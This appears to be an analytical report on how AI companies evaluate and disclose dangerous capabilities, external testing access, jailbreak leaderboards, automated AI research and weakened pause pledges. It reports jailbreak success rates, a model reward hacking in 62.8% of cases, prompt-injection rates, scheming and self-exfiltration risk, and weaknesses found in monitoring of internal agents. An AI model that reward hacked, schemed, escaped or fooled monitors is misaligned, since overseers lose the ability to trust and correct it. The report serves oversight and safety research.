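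These findings are compatible, because writing a protocol and carrying it out require different skills. Written tests may exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab, and the trial by Hong and colleagues may understate how much a model helps someone who already has laboratory skills and mainly needs a plan.

### Did any company run an uplift trial in 2026?

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index reports that no company ran human uplift trials for the flagship models it assessed. But its appendix lists preliminary results from an external "wet lab" uplift trial by Panoplia Laboratories among the evidence for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind used the trial to address what it called the "open question on the disconnect between model evaluations and real-world risk".

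The two statements can both be true. It would be more accurate to say that no company is known to have completed an uplift trial on its 2026 flagship, and that Google DeepMind cited preliminary results from a trial run by an outside laboratory. That trial probably used an earlier model, since the appendix draws partly on Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, which came out before Gemini 3.1 Pro.

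In 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials on bioweapons planning with the Claude 4 models. For Opus 4.7, experts used a scoring guide to rate how much uplift the model provided. Their ratings are useful, but this wasn't an uplift trial because there was no comparison group.

Companies release models so often that it is hard to run a trial for each one. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published six months after they finished, while Anthropic published its cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 about two months apart. A more realistic approach would be to run a large trial every year or so and use the results to interpret scores on the quicker tests. Companies could share the cost, since a trial like Hong and colleagues' can include models from several of them.

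### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Once a company can't rule out that a model is dangerous, its safety claim depends on its safeguards. Stein-Perlman said in August 2025 that the company has to stop extremists from misusing the model through its service and from stealing the model's weights. Readers need to know what the model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards work.

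FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argued that companies should report tests of their models both with and without safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that companies rarely tested a model both ways and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. Tests without safeguards show what an attacker could gain by getting around them, for example with a jailbreak or stolen weights, while tests with safeguards show how often the released model refuses. A weak model may seem safe even with poor safeguards, but the same safeguards could fail badly on a stronger successor.

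In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
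| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous when only their knowledge is measured. If the measure is refusals alone, o1 looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although it would be more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o was dangerous in absolute terms, because answering chemistry questions is much easier than making a weapon. The models are also old, and Bowen and colleagues, who used arbitrary cut-offs, describe the exercise as a proof of concept.

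Some companies have since moved closer to this kind of reporting. Meta, for example, tested both a helpful-only version of Muse Spark and the Meta AI product, and rated the risk with and without protections.

Testing without safeguards usually requires the company's cooperation. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they had to use harmless questions instead. They recommend that companies give government AI security institutes access to those versions, under strict security, so that someone outside the company can check both sets of results.

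## Testing by outsiders

Some companies also let outsiders test a new model before release, using tasks the company didn't write. The Future of Life Institute found such tests at four of the nine companies in its Summer 2026 index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai told the institute it had commissioned none. xAI didn't specify any in its card for Grok 4.1, and the institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

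These four companies are also the only ones that published their own results with a conclusion about risk. So outside testing before release adds detail where readers already have the most, and the other five companies' documents contain neither kind of evidence.

Two of the main testers are government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The others are nonprofits and firms that mostly specialize. METR studies automated AI research and loss of control, Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims), SecureBio covers biology, and Irregular covers cyberattacks. The AI company usually keeps the model on its own servers and gives the tester remote access. It also decides which version the tester gets, for how long, and what the tester may publish.

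### What the four companies arranged

The table shows the terms for each company's flagship model, from the index's appendix and the companies' survey answers.

| Company and model | Outside testers named | Deepest access to the model | Longest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased versions, with the model's full reasoning for alignment tests | Not disclosed | Testers may publish after company review |
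| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Helpful-only or base model without filters | Two to three weeks | Findings from before release need OpenAI's approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with safety filters off | Two to three weeks | Company publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Helpful-only or base model without filters | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

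Meta lists the most outside testers, but the length of its list is a poor guide to how much independent testing took place. Several of the testers helped Meta model biological threats, design experiments and interpret results, which is closer to consulting on Meta's own tests than to running separate ones. Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49% stake in 2025, tested how well Muse Spark resists harmful requests.

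Anthropic has the shortest list of outside tests, and one panellist for the index complained of its "minimal external footprint". The UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.7's cyberattack capabilities and alignment. The index lists no outside test in biology, where Anthropic itself found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed a threshold.

AI companies often pay their outside testers. OpenAI offers compensation to all of them, though some decline it, and gives them free use of its models for the tests. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has no financial ties with METR or the two government bodies. It didn't include Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular in that statement, or in its list of testers that don't depend on it commercially. Google DeepMind also pays testers for their time. Both companies say that payment never depends on the findings. That policy removes the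 most direct financial pressure, but a tester that hopes to be hired for the next model still has a reason to soften its criticism.

Control over publication probably matters more than pay. A tester can publish freely about GPT-5.5 if it tests the released model, but anything it learned before release falls under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has the final say over what goes in the system card, as Google DeepMind does over its model cards. The only publication arrangement Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro was its own summary of the testers' findings.

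Some evidence suggests that OpenAI uses this power lightly. METR published its own report on an earlier assessment and said that OpenAI's review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. But readers would be unlikely to hear of a report that a company had blocked, so this one example doesn't show how often companies soften or block reports.

OpenAI told the institute that some testers themselves prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave government testing as an example. This may be why OpenAI published no numbers from CAISI's biology tests on GPT-5.5.

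OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after broad use of the model inside the company, too late to inform the decision to start using it internally. This matters because, according to OpenAI in the same survey, a model with "High" cyber capability like GPT-5.5 could plausibly succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, provided it could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 has such tendencies or enough autonomy, and it monitors its internal coding agents.

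The Future of Life Institute writes in the main text of its index that only OpenAI disclosed when its outside tests took place relative to internal use, but the appendix includes Meta's answer that outside tests of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't specify the order. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving an unflattering answer, but Meta's answer suggests that testing before broad internal use is feasible.

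The institute found no independent review of a company's own tests at any of the nine companies. Outside testing doesn't replace such review, because a tester can find that a model fails at the tester's tasks without learning whether the company ran its own tests properly or read the results correctly.

### Three levels of access

"External testing" can range from a few days of using a chat window to weeks of examining the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes these differences by separating access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

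With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. They may also get a helpful-only version or have the safety filters turned off. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets testers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). White-box access lets testers see and change all of the model's internals.

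Testers with deeper access to a model can find things that prompting alone misses. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 2,000 attempts. A tester who samples 500 answers has about a 78% chance of never seeing it (0.9995⁵⁰⁰). With access to the model's probabilities, the tester can estimate directly how likely that answer is. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model doesn't show by default.

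Testers who know which hazardous topics were in the training data can concentrate on those. If they can also read the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), they can better tell whether the model can't answer a question or has instructions not to.

Testers who have only a week or two can try standard questions and known attacks, but they usually can't build a new test, repair a faulty one or repeat a surprising result. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

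Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, visible reasoning and filters that testers can turn off | System prompt, hazardous topics in the training data, statements about the company's own tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
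| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Detailed methods of the company's own tests, settings for tools and sampling | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | All internals, with custom training methods | Full internal test reports, breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the results |

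By this standard, the best model access that OpenAI gave any outside tester of GPT-5.5 roughly matches AL1. OpenAI also showed the UK institute prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the reasoning of the models that do the monitoring, which partly meets AL2. But no tester had continuous access for more than three weeks (15 business days), which is shorter than AL1 requires.

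The tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short on time by the same amount, and also on model access. Google DeepMind turned off the filters that act while the model is running, but didn't report giving anyone a helpful-only version, so the model's trained refusals could still have lowered its scores. The tests of Claude Opus 4.7 can't be judged properly, because Anthropic disclosed neither how long testers had access nor most of the information it shared with them.

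None of the three is known to have fully met even the lowest level, partly because the levels are demanding. Charnock and colleagues based them on their own reading of the European code, which they admit is open to interpretation. They also relied on public information, so companies may give testers more access than outsiders know. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies. AL3 is more speculative, because they found no case of outside testers trying white-box methods on a closed model.

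The shortage of time seems the easiest problem to fix, since giving testers an extra week or two requires no new technology and exposes few additional secrets. But it could delay a release, which may be why companies haven't given them more time. Deeper access could partly make up for the shortage, because seeing the model's word probabilities lets testers get more precise results from fewer attempts.

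### What outside results have added

An outside test can add to a developer's account without contradicting it, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had reported a perfect Cybench score and the vulnerabilities the model had found. The UK institute tested a different skill, carrying out a 32-step attack through a whole simulated network. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

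Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but three complete successes show that the model can link many steps together, which neither a Cybench score nor a list of vulnerabilities establishes. The result came from a government body that does not sell models, and it supported the developer's own warning.

For Claude Opus 4.7, the result of the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network is easier to understand than Anthropic's benchmark results. The model completed work that would take a person about 5 hours, out of more than 10 for the whole attack. Anthropic compared the model with Opus 4.6, which helps only readers who know what Opus 4.6 could do.

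Apollo Research's work on GPT-5.5 added less. OpenAI's internal tests had found the model "slightly more misaligned" than earlier ones, without evidence of severe problems. Apollo then found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in its comparison models. The two findings are consistent, but both judge GPT-5.5 relative to other models. If the earlier models already posed a serious risk, a new model could pose the same risk and pass both comparisons.

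### Testing without an invitation

Outsiders can also test a model after release without asking the developer. In July 2026, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) announced a public ranking of how well models' safeguards resist attack. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 attacks guided by experts. It used them on four models, with harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and about cyberattacks. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one of these areas.

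| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Expertise made attacks on Grok much more successful. Random attacks produced 63 of the jailbreaks and guided ones produced 385. If each attack counts once, about 6% of the random attacks worked, compared with 77% of the guided ones. An automated test with no expert input could have made Grok's safeguards look far stronger than they are.

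FAR.AI tested a later model than Grok 4.1, so its result doesn't strictly conflict with the 2% that xAI reported from its own jailbreak test. But the result strengthens the suspicion that xAI's jailbreaks were easy to resist.

The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't contradict Google DeepMind either, because the company based its case for the model on its lack of dangerous capabilities rather than on strong safeguards. But the result means the safeguards wouldn't offer much protection if the company misjudged those capabilities.

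The two zeros are good news but don't prove that the safeguards are secure. FAR.AI used techniques that were already public, and calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". It had also looked for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's behalf, so OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI's methods tend to find. That would be an improvement, but it would also make GPT-5.5 look more secure in FAR.AI's ranking than it is. Like other refusal tests, the ranking measures whether models refuse to help, not how capable they are.

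Some companies pay outsiders to look for such weaknesses. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and in spring 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. xAI pays up to $20,000 for conventional security flaws but excludes model behaviour, so a $58 jailbreak for Grok would not have qualified. Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. These bounties may improve the safeguards, but the public learns little from them about how strong the safeguards are.

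### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which collects independent results on 17 benchmarks. Most public information about the tracker concerns how models behave as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, the benchmarks cover topics including reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well instead of doing the task), prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads), manipulative design and ideological bias.

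No company did well on everything, and the safest models differed by hazard. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best results on reward hacking, while one of Google DeepMind's models cheated in 62.8% of cases. On prompt injection, two other Google models did best, with attackers succeeding about 2% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's open model did worst, at 94.3%.

The tracker's finding closest to dangerous-capability testing is that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This is useful because companies often report refusals of single requests. The tracker can't replace the tests companies run before release, because Gray Swan can't test a public model until people are already using it and can't turn off a closed model's safeguards.

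Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also works with companies whose models it ranks. It developed 12 safety benchmarks with Nvidia and tested GPT-5.5 for jailbreaks on OpenAI's behalf. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. OpenAI left Gray Swan and FAR.AI off its list of testers with no governance ties to the company.

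Nvidia's very poor score is some evidence that Gray Swan doesn't favour its partners. The connection with OpenAI is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI did very well on reward hacking. There is no sign that Gray Swan adjusted anything, and Anthropic, which has no known similar tie, also did well. But Gray Swan's assurance about funding doesn't cover a seat on the board of a company it ranks. Other researchers could settle the matter by repeating the tests.

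### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders who test a model for two weeks before release, or only afterwards, miss most of the time it spends inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within a company on a continuing basis. He committed Anthropic to having them whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

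OpenAI and METR were already running a similar, small-scale pilot, in which METR assesses the risks from automated AI research and loss of control at regular intervals. METR didn't test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because of this pilot and partly because it was short of capacity, but it did get early access to the model.

Continuing access could fix several of the problems with GPT-5.5's outside tests. An embedded evaluator could examine a model before staff start using it widely, and would already know how the company runs its own tests instead of starting from nothing with each release. But the evaluator might still need the company's permission to publish. The pledges will be worth much more if evaluators can report a serious disagreement without the company's approval, and if the company can't replace them afterwards.

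### Objections to wider access

The main objection to giving outsiders more access is security. A tester with a helpful-only model could misuse it or have their login stolen. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Apollo Research tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same edition of the index, and testers who work for several companies might carry know-how from one company to another.

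Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. The model can stay on the company's servers while testers use a restricted connection, with expiring accounts and logged activity. Testers can read sensitive documents on site. These measures seem adequate for AL1 and probably AL2, since companies have already let some outsiders fine-tune models and view word probabilities. They are less convincing for AL3 because some of the tools for protecting a model's internals are still slow or awkward to use on large models.

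Confidentiality agreements are another proposed safeguard. An agreement that stops a tester from leaking secrets can also give the company a veto over the tester's findings, a drawback that Charnock and colleagues don't weigh. A narrower agreement could let the company remove hazardous details and trade secrets but leave the tester free to publish its conclusions and say whether the removals changed them, as METR did.

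A company that logs testers' prompts can catch misuse, but it also gets a copy of the test, which it could use to train later models. Google DeepMind says it doesn't log or keep testers' prompts or the model's answers, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible.

A more practical objection is that company staff have to supervise the testers, and a longer test can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person to save time. That would help the companies, but METR's decision not to test GPT-5.5 directly suggests that skilled testers are scarce too. If every company gave testers 20 business days for every model, there might not be enough testers to use that time.

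In a long test, outsiders also risk examining a version of the model that the company later changes. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests, and that the model card didn't mention them. OpenAI dealt with this by giving testers both early versions of GPT-5.5 and the final candidates for release, so they could start early and check their results at the end.

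The hardest problem is that testers depend on the companies for access. Even a tester that takes no money from a company may hesitate to publish harsh findings if the company could exclude it next time. FAR.AI's ranking and the Frontier Hazard Tracker avoid this problem by testing released models, which anyone can do, but they test later and with less access. A government institute is less exposed to this pressure because its budget doesn't depend on the companies, but it still needs an invitation to test a model before release unless the law gives it the right to do so.

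## Company claims about transformative AI compared with what they report

Critics often judge AI companies by their own words. Several companies say that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, is only years away. Critics ask why companies that believe this publish so little about the dangers. Their argument goes like this:

1. A company says that transformative AI is near.
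2. It also says that such AI could cause a catastrophe.
3. A company that believes both should test its models for dangerous abilities and publish the results.
4. Many companies don't.

If all of this is true of a company, it either doesn't believe what it says or isn't acting on it.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 AI Safety Index reported that companies claimed they would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, within the decade. It contrasted these claims with the companies' preparations to keep such systems safe and under control, for which none of the seven scored above a D. One panellist called this disconnect "deeply disturbing". The index also found that only three of the seven had published substantive dangerous-capability tests, but it did not compare this finding with the AGI claims.

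The reporting gap and the planning gap are separate problems. A company could publish excellent biology tests without knowing how to control a system more capable than its own staff, or it could have a thoughtful plan but keep its test results private. A company can shrink the reporting gap within weeks by publishing what it already has, but nobody yet knows how to close the planning gap.

The weakest step in the argument is from believing that a catastrophe is possible to publishing test results. The belief is a reason to test, but a company could test in secret and act on what it finds. The case for publishing is that other people bear the risk and can't otherwise check whether the company acted. The safety reasons for withholding details of biology tests are much weaker for tests of automated AI research, because a score for fixing bugs in training code is of little use to a terrorist,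 though it might interest a competitor. Tests of automated AI research are also the most directly relevant to the companies' forecasts, since some companies expect AI to speed up its own development.

### Claims, tests and grades

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in its post *Research acceleration* that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That month, Dario Amodei wrote in his essay on pacing the frontier that recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) "is starting to happen across the industry". The table sets the companies' claims or stated aims beside their reporting on automated AI research and their grades for Existential Safety, which covers preparations for AI at least as capable as people. The last two columns come from the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which uses evidence up to 3 June.

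| Company | Claim or stated aim | Reports tests of automated AI research? | Existential Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2026: recursive self-improvement is starting | Yes (Claude Opus 4.7) | D+ |
| OpenAI | September 2026: automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Yes (GPT-5.5) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | April 2025: published a safety agenda for AGI | Yes (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | D |
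| Meta | Summer 2025: announcement on superintelligence | Yes (Muse Spark) | F |
| xAI | 2026: aims for AGI or superintelligence, by the institute's account | No (Grok 4.1) | F |
| DeepSeek | 2026: invests in research towards superintelligence, by the institute's account | No (V4) | F |
| Z.ai | 2026: aims for AGI or superintelligence, by the institute's account | No (GLM-5) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2026: aims for AGI or superintelligence, by the institute's account | No (Qwen 3.5 Max) | F |
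| Mistral | 2026: leadership plays down the risks, by the institute's account | No (Mistral Large 3) | F |

The entries for xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are based on a general statement that the assessed companies aim to build AGI or superintelligence and that many of them expect it within two to five years. This is weaker evidence than a dated forecast from a chief executive.

The four companies that report tests of automated AI research are the same four that published conclusions about biology and cyberattack. Three of them, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also have the only passing grades for Existential Safety. All three have improved since Summer 2025, when Anthropic had a D, Google DeepMind a D- and OpenAI an F. The highest grade in the 2026 edition's table is a D+. Its text states that no company exceeds a C-, which is literally true, but someone who reads only the text could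 easily think that the best companies got a C-.

According to the Future of Life Institute, panellists found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three companies with higher grades, and rated them above the rest for their safety research and support for outside researchers. Those are two of the domain's four indicators. The others are a company's strategy and its monitoring of models used inside the company.

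The institute sets an extremely high standard for a company's strategy. Ideally, the company should have a detailed agenda that is "highly likely" to solve the main problems of controlling superintelligence very soon. No researcher has one, so a low grade partly reflects the state of the science. The panellists object to the companies' choice to keep building more capable systems without such an agenda. One panellist called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

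In its 2025 agenda, Google DeepMind's safety team proposes to justify each release with a structured argument. In an "inability case", the company argues that the model cannot cause severe harm. In a "control case", it argues that its safeguards would catch a model that misbehaved. An inability case depends on dangerous-capability tests. Once those tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities, the company needs a control case, for which the science is less mature. Neither Google DeepMind nor any other leading AI company has published a maximum acceptable probability that such safeguards fail.

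Anthropic has put much of its hope in interpretability, research into what happens inside a model. In 2025, Amodei set a goal of tools that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. One panellist objected that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it, and that "most" isn't enough. Both points are fair, although a company has to detect a problem before it can respond.

### How companies test for automated AI research

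A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its own successors, which would leave less time to test each one. All four companies that report on this ability concluded that their models were below the danger level, but they measured different things.

Anthropic relies mainly on watching its own progress. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7 below its threshold because it had seen no sustained doubling in the speed at which its models improve, and because the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones.

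To look for a doubling, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number for each model, and compares how fast that number has risen at different times. If the number had been rising by 15 points a year, a doubling would mean 30 points a year. After three months, the faster rate would have added less than 4 extra points, and one unusually good model could account for that. The company therefore has to wait to see whether a faster rate lasts, and by then the acceleration has been under way for some time. Anthropic also tries to count only acceleration caused by AI. This is sensible, because extra staff or computing power could also speed up progress, but separating the causes takes judgement.

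The finding about replacing staff is entirely a judgement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees its safety framework, made it after talking to colleagues and observing their work. The company also surveyed staff and tested the model on tasks such as training a language model and writing a compiler, but didn't base the decision on the task scores. That may be the right choice if the tasks have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, but it also means outsiders can't check the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi calls Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well.

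OpenAI relies more on tests. It gave GPT-5.5 four kinds of task:

- making changes to a large internal code base, which hidden tests then checked
- 30 data-science competitions, where success meant at least a bronze medal
- 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, plus six exercises in finding misbehaving models
- 20 problems that had each held up OpenAI's research, by at least a day of a senior employee's time

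The bugs and hold-ups make good test problems because they come from real research and the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But outsiders can't repeat tests built from a company's private records, and with 20 problems, each one is worth five percentage points of the score. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had no "plausible chance" of reaching "High" in this area because it was only modestly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking. As with OpenAI's biology tests, comparing a model with the previous one can miss gains that build up over several releases.

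Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on RE-Bench, a public set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. It left out two tasks that need internet access. The company scores the model against solutions written by people. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Pro, but its average score was below Google DeepMind's alert threshold. The company reasons that a model that does poorly on a narrow set of tasks is unlikely to speed up AI research much. This makes sense for low scores, but a high score would be much weaker evidence that a model could speed up research, because real research also involves choosing what to work on and running projects that last for months.

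Meta treats automated AI research as part of a wider risk of losing control of AI. It assessed whether Muse Spark could accelerate AI development beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it. Meta judged the model too limited for the long, creative work this would take, and rated the overall risk "moderate or lower". To keep the model from remembering answers, Meta removed its test competitions from the training data and blocked internet access.

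xAI published nothing on automated AI research in its card for Grok 4.1, one of what a panellist called "gaping holes" in its risk assessment. The institute found nothing from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral either.

### Anthropic's 26% figure

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. Earlier that month, in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had described the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". The company found that the model's effect on its research speed was "in line with current trends", which suggests it hadn't seen the doubling it looks for.

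The two claims can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their usual speed. Research would then take 74% as long as before, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), well short of double. In practice, Claude's share also takes some time, and people have to check it.

Claude presumably also helps with the work that people lead. If it made people 1.5 times as fast at the remaining 74%, and its own share still took no time, the work overall would go just over twice as fast (1.5 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 2.03). The 26% figure therefore makes Anthropic's finding harder to take on trust but doesn't disprove it.

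Faster research doesn't necessarily mean models improve faster. Researchers who write experiments twice as quickly may still have to wait for the computers to run them. This may be why Anthropic found no doubling in progress even though its staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them, on average, four times as productive. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them.

By September, according to Anthropic, outside testing by METR had produced findings consistent with the company's own assessment. In November, thezvi reports, METR estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. A few days later, on 9 November, Anthropic released its next model and again judged that it hadn't crossed the threshold (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

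thezvi argues that Anthropic couldn't be confident of this after METR's report. He seems right about the confidence, because an estimate of 1.9 with an upper end of 3 doesn't rule out a doubling. It doesn't establish one either. METR's figure also refers to a later model that Anthropic was using internally, although thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability.

Anthropic's own judgement of whether a model has crossed this threshold helps determine when outside review is compulsory. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Anthropic's framework, an outsider must review a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and Anthropic has removed significant material from the published version.

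### Why internal use matters here

Most dangers from biology or cyber capabilities grow when a company releases a model to the public. Automated AI research can be dangerous without a release, because the company is the main user. For example, Anthropic's researchers were using the model that METR's estimate refers to, but customers were not.

Models used inside a company may also have access to resources that customers don't, and outsiders may not know that these models exist. A model with bad aims, or one that an attacker had tampered with, could distort safety research, put weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of its successors.

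*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what companies should report about their internal use of AI models. It defines internal use by the task rather than by who has access to the model, so a publicly available model counts if the company uses it for AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining its core systems. This is useful because a definition limited to secret models would leave out much of the work that Claude does at Anthropic.

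Their proposed disclosures fall into four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models relate to public ones, their scores on a few tests of AI research, and their share of the computing power that the company spends on running models
- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
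- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it would respond to worrying behaviour

A company could report new scores with each major update and at least every 90 days. For sensitive subjects, it could publish a summary and give regulators or trusted outsiders the details. Charnock and colleagues point out that some of this already happens. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions.

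Answers to the questions about usage would probably tell outsiders the most. Test scores are less useful because, by the paper's own account, the recommended tests may soon be too easy for the best models. Anthropic's 26% figure partly answers the question about which work Claude does, but "under human supervision" could mean that an expert checks every change or that someone skims a daily summary. The proportion of changes that an expert reviews would show how close the supervision is.

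If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might rush to do the same, so Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such figures only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality. They also accept that a company may dislike a regulator's conclusions about its practices, and that no form of summary can remove that risk. California already has rules on risks from internal use, but they don't specify which facts about that use a company must disclose.

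### Weaker pledges to pause

A test result matters more if the company has promised in advance to act on it. The strongest promise in the early safety frameworks was to stop developing or releasing a model that was too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that all four leading companies had since weakened or dropped that promise.

| Company | Earlier promise | Current position |
|---|---|---|
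| Anthropic | Pause whenever its models outgrow its safety procedures (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (2026) |
| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" or below after protections | Halt development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (2025) |
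| Google DeepMind | "Would" put release or development on hold (version 1.0), later "may" (version 2.0) | No commitment (version 3.1, 2026) |
| Meta | "Stop" at the critical threshold | "Develop with Mitigations" (2026) |

Panellists judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panellists share the institute's concerns about AI risk, but anyone can check the table by comparing the old and new wording.

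Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, so a careful company that stops alone could make things worse by leaving the lead to a careless one. This could well be true, but if every company stops only when its competitors do, none will stop first. Anthropic's condition also gives a company no duty to delay if it believes it is behind or barely ahead.

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these calls apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. The companies haven't defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Their revised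 frameworks also make restraint depend on competitors.

A weaker pledge makes test results less informative about what a company will do next, though the company can still pause voluntarily. Meta's old framework required work to stop on a model found to have reached the critical threshold. The new one allows work to continue with added protections, and readers have to judge whether those protections are good enough.

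### Changes that companies didn't point out

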